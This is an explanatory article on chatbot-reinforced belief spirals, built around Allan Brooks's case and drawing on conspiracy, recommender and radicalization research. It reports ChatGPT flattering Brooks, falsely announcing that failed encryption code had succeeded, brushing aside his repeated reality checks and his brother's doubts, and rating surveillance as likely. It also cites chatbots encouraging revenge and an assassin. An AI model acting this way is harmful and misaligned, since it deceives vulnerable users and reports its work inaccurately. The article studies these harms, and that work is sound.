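# What radicalization and cult recruitment research says about chatbot-reinforced belief spirals

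## What is a chatbot-reinforced belief spiral?

A chatbot-reinforced belief spiral is a series of conversations, often spread over weeks or months, in which a person and a chatbot make an unusual belief stronger and more elaborate. The belief may be grandiose (a discovery that will overturn physics), mystical (a conscious being has woken inside the software) or paranoid (the security services are watching). Reports of such conversations multiplied in 2025, when several hundred million people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. Journalists often call the result "AI psychosis". Some of these people spent time in psychiatric wards, and others had no history of mental illness.

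### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, who gave his whole ChatGPT history to the New York Times. The newspaper based its account, syndicated in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, on a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine profile, adds dates and further quotations.

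On 6 May 2025 Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. When the conversation moved to physics, Brooks said that current mathematics seemed to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that reply as the turning point, when the responses changed from mostly plain and accurate to flattering. Around midnight Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent.

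Within days the conversation had produced a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time, and the chatbot had been named Lawrence, after the butler in an old joke among Brooks's friends. They then moved on to breaking encryption. ChatGPT wrote some real programs, and when these made little progress it produced text announcing success. Brooks could not read the code. Because a real break would have left banks and governments open to attack, Brooks felt he had a duty to warn people. On 15 May he began sending messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT's replies attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings, and on 17 May they rated surveillance by a security agency as "now probable". Brooks began checking through his curtains for a black van before he went out.

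Brooks had doubts throughout, and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. He got reassurance each time. On 13 May he asked whether the whole thing was a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation. That was roughly correct, but ChatGPT denied it. His older brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT answered with a list of reasons why the brother was mistaken and offered to write a toned-down version of the story for him. Brooks's friends were little help, because the screenshots had excited several of them too. By this time he was spending more than ten hours a day in the conversation, eating and sleeping badly, and smoking more cannabis.

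Brooks stopped believing the theory after consulting a second chatbot, Google's Gemini. The first time he tried it, his question largely assumed the theory was right, and Gemini replied that such work would be genius of an almost unprecedented kind. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely a framework like this was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of its being real was near zero. Brooks then passed messages between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded and apologized. The episode lasted 19 days by Milton's dates and 21 by the newspaper's, and took about 300 hours. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. He sued OpenAI that November.

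### How a chatbot arrives at its next reply

Gemini gave Brooks opposite answers because he had given it different text to work from. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of human writing to predict which words to string together, according to an explainer from McGill University. Before each reply, the program processes its context, which includes the earlier messages, any stored memories about the user, and the newest message. It predicts a likely next fragment of text, adds it, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. When the user writes again, the program follows the same procedure with its own last reply added to the context. The procedure doesn't check the story against the outside world unless the chatbot also runs a search or a calculation and reports the result accurately.

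Toner calls such systems "improv machines" because each reply builds on the conversation so far, as an improv actor's line builds on the scene. After hundreds of messages about earth-shattering mathematics, advice to get some sleep and call a friend wouldn't fit. The New York Times reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's transcript, each under 20 messages long, to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then current models from Anthropic and Google, and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. The test was small and the models are now old, but it suggests that the accumulated text, rather than some peculiarity of ChatGPT, explains a good part of ChatGPT's behavior.

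Memory makes the accumulation harder to escape. Opening a new chat used to clear the context. In early 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT recall earlier chats (the newspaper dates this to February, Milton to April) and turned the feature on by default, so a new conversation could begin with the old story already in it. Toner thinks this may have made matters worse. Reports of delusional chats rose at about the same time, but so did the number of users.

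The other ingredient is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) traces it to a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample replies, and developers then adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. People like hearing that they are right, so the adjustment rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the chatbot so sycophantic that users complained and the company withdrew it within days. Brooks began asking about pi roughly a week later, so he was talking to the earlier version, which OpenAI had restored and described as more balanced.

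Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the Brooks chats in full. He ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the classifiers marked 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 percent as praise of Brooks's uniqueness. These are automated labels on a single conversation that had gone badly wrong, and without an ordinary conversation for comparison, the percentages don't establish how unusual it was.

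All of this happened without reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence or against people who do not share it. Friends and professionals normally provide some of it in conversation. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) treat its absence as a defining feature of the reported cases. Brooks did try to test his belief, but mostly in the same conversation that had produced it.

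### Delusions and other strong beliefs

The standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. An overvalued idea is a belief that dominates a person's life and goes beyond the evidence, but that the person can still sometimes doubt. Both terms describe how someone holds a belief, while "conspiracy belief" and "extremist belief" describe its content. A conspiracy belief explains events as the result of secret plots by powerful people, and many healthy people hold one. An extremist belief justifies violence for a political, social or religious cause.

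A spiral can involve any of these, because a chatbot can elaborate on a belief whatever its subject and whether or not the user is ill. Brooks started with a grand theory and within two weeks believed he was caught up in a surveillance plot. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that, from what he has seen since in a support group, he distinguishes delusions about mathematics and science, spiritual delusions, and persecutory ones in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal quarrel. Tong and colleagues also cite a user bent on revenge who received the reply "You should want blood."

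Clinicians disagreed about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither judgment is conclusive, because Vasan did not examine Brooks and the therapist met him only after the episode had ended. Brooks constantly doubted the belief and dropped it quickly once Gemini contradicted it, which looks more like an overvalued idea than a delusion. Augustin and colleagues suspect that this is true more widely, and that the relevant weaknesses in previously healthy people may be confirmation bias, overvalued ideas and susceptibility to social influence rather than the disordered thinking of schizophrenia.

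### Four roles for the chatbot, and a quarrel over the name

Computer scientist Matthew Flathers, psychiatrist John Torous and patient adviser Spencer Roux have proposed sorting cases by what the chatbot does. Torous explained the scheme in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens an existing illness. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until an all-night chatbot romance costs them sleep and company.
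- **Coauthor:** it helps to build a story that moves the user toward risky acts. His example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his idea of himself as an assassin.
- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot, for instance that it is conscious or has supernatural powers. A person who is developing schizophrenia may believe this, and would probably go on to develop the illness with the chatbot taken away.

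A chatbot can fill several of these roles in one case, because catalyst and amplifier depend on the user's medical history, while coauthor and object depend on what is in the conversation. ChatGPT was plainly a coauthor for Brooks. It came close to being an object on 18 May, when he asked whether it was self-aware and its answer hinted that it was. It is much harder to tell whether ChatGPT was also a catalyst, since we would need to know what would have happened without it, and lost sleep and cannabis are rival explanations. The same difficulty arises in what is probably the first peer-reviewed clinical case, published by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes the patient as a woman with no history of psychosis but several risk factors for it.

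This uncertainty about cause drives the dispute over the name. "AI psychosis" is a media label, not a diagnosis, and the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) keeps it in quotation marks. Torous complains that the label now covers any case in which AI plays some part, which makes it hard to identify the people whom a chatbot may really have made ill. Joseph Pierre, one of the San Francisco psychiatrists, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which means only that the two occurred together. Tong and colleagues use "AI-induced psychosis" but say they do not mean "induced" causally. A commentary, *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, describes a familiar illness in contemporary form, though it adds that collusion is easier with a machine that answers back. Kumari and Otermans (2026), however, argue in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in the British Journal of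 Psychiatry, that the phenomenon is no longer just a hypothesis and that research should move on to mechanisms.

Both camps can be right, since the cases may be real without being a new disease. But the word "psychosis" also excludes people who were never psychotic, and Brooks may be one of them. The term "belief spiral" describes the process without assuming a diagnosis.

### How common are spirals?

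Nobody knows how common these spirals are. The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to over half a million people. But the estimate counts signs of illness regardless of how the chatbot replied. It includes people who were already ill and may have received sensible replies, and it could miss someone like Brooks, whose messages were largely about mathematics. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially and that for rare conditions even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based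 chatbots*, point out that no outsider has verified the figures. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, objects that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

In a second large count, researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, and only some of those involved confirming a delusion.

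Hospital records give smaller numbers but more clinical detail. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, led a team that searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of them. The 38 are 0.07 percent of the patients searched, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because the two figures count different things in different populations. Staff had not asked patients about chatbots systematically, so the study cannot give a rate, and notes of this kind cannot establish cause. Østergaard says there are many more cases than these 38. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that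 he had expected a wave of patients, but it never came.

Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reported on a study at one large medical center where 61 percent of the cases were patients in their first episode of psychosis. This could mean that chatbots help set off first episodes, but it could equally mean that people falling ill for the first time, without a diagnosis or a doctor, talk to chatbots about what is happening to them.

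The Human Line Project, a support organization that now employs Brooks, keeps the best-known tally of individual cases. It had helped 357 people, up from an earlier count of nearly 300, by the time The Logic reported on a Stanford study of chat logs in 2026. The stories it has collected come from 22 countries and include 15 suicides and 90 hospitalizations, according to a Guardian article that Irish Tech News quotes. The tally covers only people who sought help or whose relatives did, so the number of other cases is unknown. It is also not fully independent of the research, because the project referred 12 of the 19 cases in the Stanford study. Little research has been published. Of the 119 papers that Diel and colleagues reviewed, seven dealt with AI psychosis.

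### Why look to radicalization and cults?

Psychiatrists have described delusions about radio, television and the internet for as long as those technologies have existed. That literature mainly covers people who were ill and machines that were not in fact responding to them. It is less useful for understanding a man with a job, three children and no psychiatric history who adopts an extraordinary belief step by step in conversation with a chatbot, while repeatedly asking whether it is true.

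For decades, researchers who study conspiracy communities, violent movements and cults have worked on the closer problem of how people without a mental disorder come to hold beliefs that make them lose their work and their families, and how some of them later give those beliefs up. These researchers would recognize much in the Brooks transcript, such as the lavish early praise, the urgent mission and the ready explanation for a brother's doubts. People who help former users also draw the parallel with cults, and The Hustle heads part of its article on the Human Line Project "Leaving the cult". But a cult has a leader, other members and an existing doctrine, while Brooks had a chatbot and a few enthusiastic friends. The older research can explain his three weeks only if the mechanisms it describes still work without those features of a cult.

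## How do people go down conspiracy rabbit holes?

A conspiracy "rabbit hole" is popularly understood as a path from one intriguing claim to a whole worldview of secret plots. The image comes from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice follows a rabbit underground without considering how she will get out. Allan Brooks followed a similar path over three weeks, from a video about pi to checking the street for a black van. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed explanations for how people make this descent, and other researchers have tested parts of those explanations using monthly surveys, Reddit archives and YouTube viewing records. Most of the tests suggest that the descent is slower than the image implies and that fewer people make it.

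### Rabbit Hole Syndrome

In *Rabbit Hole Syndrome* (2022), the psychologists Sutton and Douglas divide the process into three phases: inadvertent entry, acceleration and entrenchment. They call the syndrome hypothetical because, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically studied whether or why people fall into rabbit holes. They pieced their account together from anecdotal reports and studies of single mechanisms.

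People enter conspiracy rabbit holes without meaning to become committed believers. Some find a theory entertaining, and others get to know a member of a conspiracy community online. Sometimes interest in a theory about one event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, leads to interest in theories about others. Sutton and Douglas cite their earlier finding that people seem unable to detect how exposure to conspiracy theories has changed their beliefs, so newcomers may not notice the change.

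Belief then grows slowly at first and faster later. The proposed cause is feedback, in which a belief changes something in the person's life and the change strengthens the belief. Someone who feels uncertain or undervalued turns to a conspiracy theory for relief, but the theory makes them feel worse, so they go back for more. A study of Facebook users found that as conspiracy beliefs strengthened, people interacted more with like-minded people, avoided those who challenged them and consumed more conspiracy content. They may also start to think of themselves as "truthers", an identity that requires deeper commitment. Pattern-seeking creates another feedback loop, because conspiracy theorists look for connections between events, and once they believe several theories, they start connecting those too. QAnon, for example, links an alleged pedophile ring in a Washington pizza shop to the origins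 of COVID-19.

In the last phase, the belief becomes hard to give up. A community of believers may now give people the friends and certainty they lost earlier because of the theories. Some believers also change their standards of evidence, treating imagination as a legitimate route to knowledge and doubting the nature of reality. Factual rebuttals are then unlikely to persuade them. Sutton and Douglas acknowledge that psychologists know little about people at this stage and that such people rarely volunteer for research. They also leave open why most people who encounter a conspiracy theory never reach this stage.

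Several of these loops depend on other believers, whose role the chatbot would have to fill in a belief spiral. But a person can look for patterns alone, and in Brooks's chat even the security agencies' silence became part of the pattern.

### The semantic cascade

*Online Conspiracy Rabbit Hole as a Semantic Cascade* (Rao and Greve, 2026) focuses more on the content of the theories than on the believer's needs. In a semantic cascade, each theory a person adopts tends to be close in meaning to one they already hold. Rao and Greve, both organizational researchers, measure this closeness with embeddings, according to a summary of their book *Ctrl+Alt+Doubt*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word or sentence, so that expressions used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They use the distance between two lists to measure how far apart two theories are in meaning.

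Like Sutton and Douglas, Rao and Greve start with people who enter inadvertently, but they describe this stage in more detail. People first accept a "gateway theory", a claim that is easy to believe, then move to closely related theories as the threat around them rises. They adopt each new theory sooner the more theories they have already endorsed and the more recently they took up the last one. Finally, they diversify. When a new crisis arrives, they produce theories about it that are far in meaning from their old ones, as happened when the Black Lives Matter protests began during the pandemic.

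For an earlier study, Greve, Rao and two Stanford doctoral students collected about 700,000 tweets about COVID-19 that 8,000 users posted between January and July 2020. According to the American Sociological Association's *Making Sense Out of Conspiracy Theories*, they sorted the conspiracy claims into 13 topics with a program that groups words by how they occur together in short texts. Greve writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Conspiracy Talk Helps People Make Sense of the World* that a user's first conspiracy theory was a gateway theory 40 percent of the time, such as the claim that officials were miscounting deaths. Users were more likely to tweet conspiracy theories once they had done so before. They added theories as infections rose and when other people retweeted them, and some put contradictory theories into a single tweet.

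The 40 percent figure only partially supports the gateway idea, since most users started somewhere else. The contradictions also call for caution, because a person who tweets two incompatible explanations can hardly be firmly convinced of both. Greve thinks such users are most firmly convinced that the official account is false, and pick whichever theory supports that view at the moment.

Greve also notes that this talk had no lasting charismatic leader. Attention shifted from week to week to whoever was getting the most retweets. So people can accumulate conspiracy theories without a leader or a fixed doctrine, which makes a comparison with chatbots easier. These users did have an audience, though, and its approval was associated with further theories, whereas a chatbot user gets approval from the chatbot after every message.

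### Does one conspiracy belief lead to others?

Both accounts assume that holding one conspiracy belief makes a person more likely to adopt the next. The idea goes back to the psychologist Ted Goertzel, who suggested in 1994 that conspiracy beliefs form a "monological" system in which each supports the others. People who believe one conspiracy theory do tend to believe others, but this would also happen if some people were simply more suspicious and none of their beliefs affected the rest. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell these explanations apart.

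Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders every month from March to September 2021. Participants rated ten conspiracy theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their beliefs changed very little, though this was the second year of the pandemic, with lockdowns and a vaccination campaign under way. For example, 13.7 percent agreed in the first survey that a secretive group was planning to rule the world, and 13.9 percent agreed in the last. About 91 percent of the variation in overall scores came from differences between people, and the rest came from changes within a person and measurement error. Each theory gained some converts and lost a similar number of believers. The researchers concluded that if people do fall down a rabbit hole, it is typically "one with a rather gradual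 ...".

A second paper, *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory Lead a Person to Believe in Others?* (Williams, Marques and colleagues, 2025), tested Goertzel's causal claim directly. It analyzed seven monthly surveys of what appear to be the same 498 people and 13 monthly surveys of a new group of 978, which included Britons. Its statistical model estimates each person's usual level of belief in each theory, then tests whether believing theory A more than usual in one month tends to precede believing theory B more than usual in a later month. Because the model compares each person with their own average, a suspicious temperament cannot produce the result.

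Belief in one theory predicted a later rise in belief in others, but Dolan (2025), in *New research supports the "rabbit hole" model of conspiratorial thinking*, puts the typical effect at only a few hundredths of a point on the five-point scale. In the first group, the average of the 90 effects of one theory on another was statistically significant, but no individual effect was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the second group, the average was again positive and small, and one individual effect remained significant after the correction. Williams told Dolan that developing one such belief probably makes others more likely, "but only very slightly!"

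Even this may be too strong. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reanalyzes the same data with two further kinds of statistical model. The estimated effect of one belief on another was positive in some models, negative in others and absent in the rest, so the surveys do not establish that one causes the other.

Still, surveys like these could easily miss the people Sutton and Douglas have in mind. Few participants in the 2024 study agreed strongly with several theories, and the scores of those with higher average belief changed most. A sharp rise in belief among a handful of people would barely shift an average over hundreds. The theories were also well known, and a new one might change minds faster. The surveys were a month apart, and Brooks took up his theory and abandoned it in about three weeks, so the whole episode could have fallen between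 two surveys.

### Four pathways through Reddit

Online archives record behavior in more detail and include more committed people. *Pathways through Conspiracy* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2022) followed 36,314 Reddit users from their first comment in r/conspiracy, the site's largest conspiracy forum. They wrote 169 million comments across 4,756 of Reddit's topical forums. Each had posted at least 20 comments in r/conspiracy over at least a year, so the sample leaves out casual visitors.

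The researchers divided each person's comments into ten equal batches in order of time. They gave every forum a similarity score according to how many users it shared with r/conspiracy, using r/science as the opposite pole. A person's conspiracy engagement in a batch is the average score of the forums they commented in, weighted by their number of comments in each:

C = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nⱼsⱼ) / N

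Here n is the number of comments in a forum, s is that forum's score and N is the total number of comments in the batch. A program then grouped people whose scores followed similar patterns, which produced four pathways: steady high, increasing, decreasing and steady low.

People on the steady high and increasing pathways used more and more of the conspiracy forums' insider vocabulary and commented repeatedly in threads where a few people did most of the talking. They also moved toward forums that discuss conspiracies of every kind, which fits Rao and Greve's diversification better than the idea that people narrow their focus to one fringe topic. People on the decreasing pathway kept to specialized topics, talked with a wider mix of people and never picked up as much of the vocabulary. Angry and anxious language declined over time on all four pathways, so growing anger does not explain why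 some people stayed and others drifted away.

The decreasing pathway shows that regular participants can drift off without anyone stepping in. But Phadke and colleagues measured where people commented, not what they believed, so someone who posted for years to mock conspiracy theorists would count as highly engaged. The results are also correlations, so they don't show whether learning the insider vocabulary drew people further in or whether people who were going to stay anyway were more likely to learn it.

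### Selection and influence

These two readings of the Reddit data illustrate the two basic explanations for why a setting is full of people with extreme beliefs. One is selection, in which people already inclined to such beliefs go there. The other is influence, in which the setting changes the people who enter it. Both can operate at once and reinforce each other, but they call for different remedies. Changing the setting should reduce extreme belief if influence dominates, but the same people may find another setting if selection does.

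Some evidence from Reddit suggests that conspiracy forums attract people who are already inclined toward conspiracy theories. Phadke and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of this in what people wrote before they joined r/conspiracy. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) covers the period after the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in jail in 2019, when some newcomers found the forum by themselves and others came because Reddit had displayed it on its homepage. Those whose first post was about Epstein stayed longer than those who first posted about something else. The paper suggests this is because the subject attracted people who were already more interested in conspiracy theories.

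Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on YouTube. In the late 2010s, many critics accused its recommender, the program that chooses which videos to suggest next, of radicalizing viewers by suggesting ever more extreme videos. In 2019, YouTube changed the program to recommend less of what it called borderline content. Both studies below use data from after that change.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans did online between July and December 2020, including which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended. The researchers used expert lists to identify "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable, and openly extremist ones. Fifteen percent of participants watched any videos from alternative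 channels, and 6 percent watched any from extremist channels. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit-hole events, which earlier writers had never defined precisely. They applied four conditions, each on top of the last:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
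| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video comes from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person does not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribes to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most viewers of alternative and extremist channels had evidently chosen them. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative videos, and about half of visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on social media. Attitudes recorded two years earlier also predicted viewing. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for people with the lowest scores for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey, and 383 minutes for those with the highest.

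Because the attitudes came first, this is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't rule out influence before 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalized the most susceptible people before the 2019 change, and they treat their counts as a lower bound. Three percent of participants is a small share, but the same share of YouTube's audience would be a very large number of people.

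Viewing records cannot show what people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimates this using automated accounts. The study took the real viewing histories of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right videos, from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had identical information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations instead. One chose the top suggestion beside the video, one chose a random suggestion from the same list, and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

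The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. On a scale where zero is the political center, the estimated baseline gap was 0.047 points for the homepage, 0.029 for the top suggestion beside the video and 0.016 for a random suggestion there. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history, so the heaviest viewers of that material were choosing more extreme videos than YouTube recommended. The gap did not change as the accounts watched more videos.

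In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. Homepage recommendations took longer to adjust.

An older kind of test, in which automated accounts follow recommendations, has found ideologically slanted suggestions. The results are compatible, because a slanted suggestion may still be milder than what the viewer would have picked. A recommender can also narrow its suggestions quickly for someone who keeps searching for one kind of material. For *Absorbed by the Flat Earth* (2026), a researcher opened a new TikTok account, searched only for conspiracy material and skipped everything else. After about two hours, almost every suggested video was conspiratorial. Because the researcher deliberately steered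 a single account, the test shows how a feed can follow a determined user, but not how often a feed leads an uninterested user to conspiracy material.

The YouTube studies favor selection as the explanation for who watched extreme videos after 2019, but less clearly as an explanation for belief. Neither study measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind, and automated accounts can't show such a change. The viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues replayed also reflected any effect YouTube had already had on those viewers' tastes.

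### From recommenders to chatbots

This result does not establish that people who spiral with chatbots were heading that way regardless, because a recommender can only choose among videos that already exist. People usually make those videos for a broad audience, so a viewer with an unusual idea soon runs out of videos about it. No recommender could have sent Brooks to a video on "chronoarithmics", because the theory did not exist until he and ChatGPT developed it. A chatbot can keep writing new material for one person indefinitely, in that person's terms. It can also answer the specific doubts that a user's brother raises, which a video cannot do.

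YouTube and chatbots also respond differently when a user changes direction. YouTube's sidebar suggestions lost their slant after about 30 moderate videos. In a long chat, the old story stays in the context, so changing direction does not clear it in the same way.

For these reasons, the null results on recommenders leave the question open for chatbots. They do not show that chatbots have more influence, and selection may still determine who spends hundreds of hours in such a conversation. The method used to study YouTube also does not transfer directly to chatbots. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could separate a viewer's choices from YouTube's recommendations because an automated account can replay the 60 videos the person watched, whatever YouTube suggests along the way. Researchers cannot replay Brooks's messages to a more skeptical chatbot in the same way, because he wrote each one in answer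 to the reply he had just read.

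## How do people become radicalized?

Radicalization is the gradual adoption of extremist beliefs, which justify violence for a cause. Researchers have to separate selection from influence, as the YouTube researchers did, and explain why a few believers act when nearly all do not. Most belief spirals have nothing to do with violence. Allan Brooks's theory, for instance, gave him no reason to hurt anyone. The research is still relevant to people like him because it covers how someone comes to feel responsible for an urgent mission and what other people contribute to that feeling.

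### Stairs, pyramids and the wish to matter

Many accounts describe radicalization as a series of stages. In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared it to a narrowing staircase, where people see fewer choices on each higher floor. Everyone starts on the ground floor, judging whether society treats them fairly. People who feel wronged climb to the first floor and look for a legitimate remedy. If they find none, they go up to the second and turn their anger on an enemy. On the third they adopt the morality of an organization that fights this enemy. On the fourth they join it and divide the world into "us" and "them", and on the fifth a few of them kill. If the model is right, people go through these steps in order, and making society fairer prevents more terrorism than catching individual terrorists, because others on the stairs will replace them.

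The main objection is that most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and that some people act without first climbing the lower steps. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore proposed two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathize with it and those who justify violence for it, to a few who feel personally obliged to fight. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and a high place on one does not imply a high place on the other. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a plan for a systematic review, adds that people can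 become terrorists without holding radical beliefs. Some people join a violent group to follow a friend or for excitement, and learn the ideology later.

Opinion still matters, since Wolfowicz and colleagues also report strong correlations between radical attitudes, intentions and behavior. But the two pyramids classify people without explaining what moves them up either one. They imply that a chatbot usually won't make a user act just by strengthening the user's belief.

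Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues attribute radicalization to needs, narratives and networks. The central need is to matter, which they call the significance quest. It becomes urgent after a humiliation or failure, or when someone sees a chance of glory. The narrative is a story in which violence for a cause is the way to matter. The network is the people who vouch for the narrative and respect those who follow it. On this account, a person who badly wants to matter will turn to violence only if the narrative and the network lead them to it. That could explain why Brooks's mission led him to write warnings, since in his story the way to matter was to save the banks from attack.

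A recent British case shows how the three parts can combine. The sentencing remarks in *R v Muhammad Billal* (Central Criminal Court, 2026) describe a young man who moved from Italy to Lancashire at about 13. He had few or no close friends and felt he did not belong in Italy, England or Pakistan, where his parents came from. In 2023 he came across Islamic State songs on TikTok, which then showed him more. By January 2024 he was in a Telegram group of about 25 extremists and spent around five hours a day reading the documents they shared. He came to hate everyone outside the ideology, including his parents, and stopped going to his mosque because he found the imam too moderate. He had wanted to die since he was 16, and the idea of martyrdom made death attractive to him.

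Billal tried to buy a gun for an attack in Britain, then canceled the order and prepared to join Islamic State in Somalia instead. His online contacts questioned him about his commitment, told him how to avoid suspicion and paid for his visa. Police stopped him at Manchester Airport that November. His probation officer thought his lack of belonging was a significant factor and that he had been looking for brotherhood online. Much of this history is his own account, given while he was awaiting sentence, when he had reason to stress his vulnerability. But the searches and messages on his phone independently document the preparations and show that his contacts gave him practical help as well as approval.

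### Which circumstances go with radicalization?

A single case cannot show which parts of a person's life contributed to their radicalization. Many teenagers are lonely, for example, but never join an extremist group. Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies from 20 mostly wealthy countries to measure how strongly 101 factors correlate with radical attitudes. Fewer studies had examined radical intentions and behavior, so the team could assess only 45 factors for intentions and 33 for behavior.

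They expressed each relationship as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent. Most of the correlations were small or very small, but a few were moderate (0.30 to 0.49) or large (0.50 to 0.63). Background characteristics such as education and income tended to matter least. Psychological factors tended to matter most, along with factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control, thrill-seeking and delinquent friends.

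The weak results for background characteristics contradict a popular picture of terrorists as poor and unemployed. In one study the review cites, 90 percent of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60 percent of the general population. Some of the factors that professionals rely on most when assessing risk also had fairly small correlations. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so even a large correlation may not be causal.

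A second review deals with the media. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, found 49 observational studies and only four experiments. In the experiments, a single exposure to material that might radicalize people raised radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. The observational studies gave these correlations:

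| Media use | Radical attitudes | Radical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | – |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Passive exposure means encountering radical content, and active exposure means interacting with it or with other people around it. The correlations between exposure and radicalization are modest compared with those for other known risk factors for radical attitudes, but relatively large compared with those for radical behavior. The reviewers rate the evidence as low quality. People who already hold radical views look for radical content, so the correlations could reflect this selection as well as the content's influence.

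The review compares kinds of media, so it doesn't settle whether meeting a recruiter online has less effect than meeting one in person. Many cases may also not be purely online or offline. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that online and offline radicalization often interact, especially late in the process.

### Four stages with AI in them

Kunst and colleagues combine older stage models with research on recommenders and chatbots. They propose four stages and describe events or interventions that could give a person a way out.

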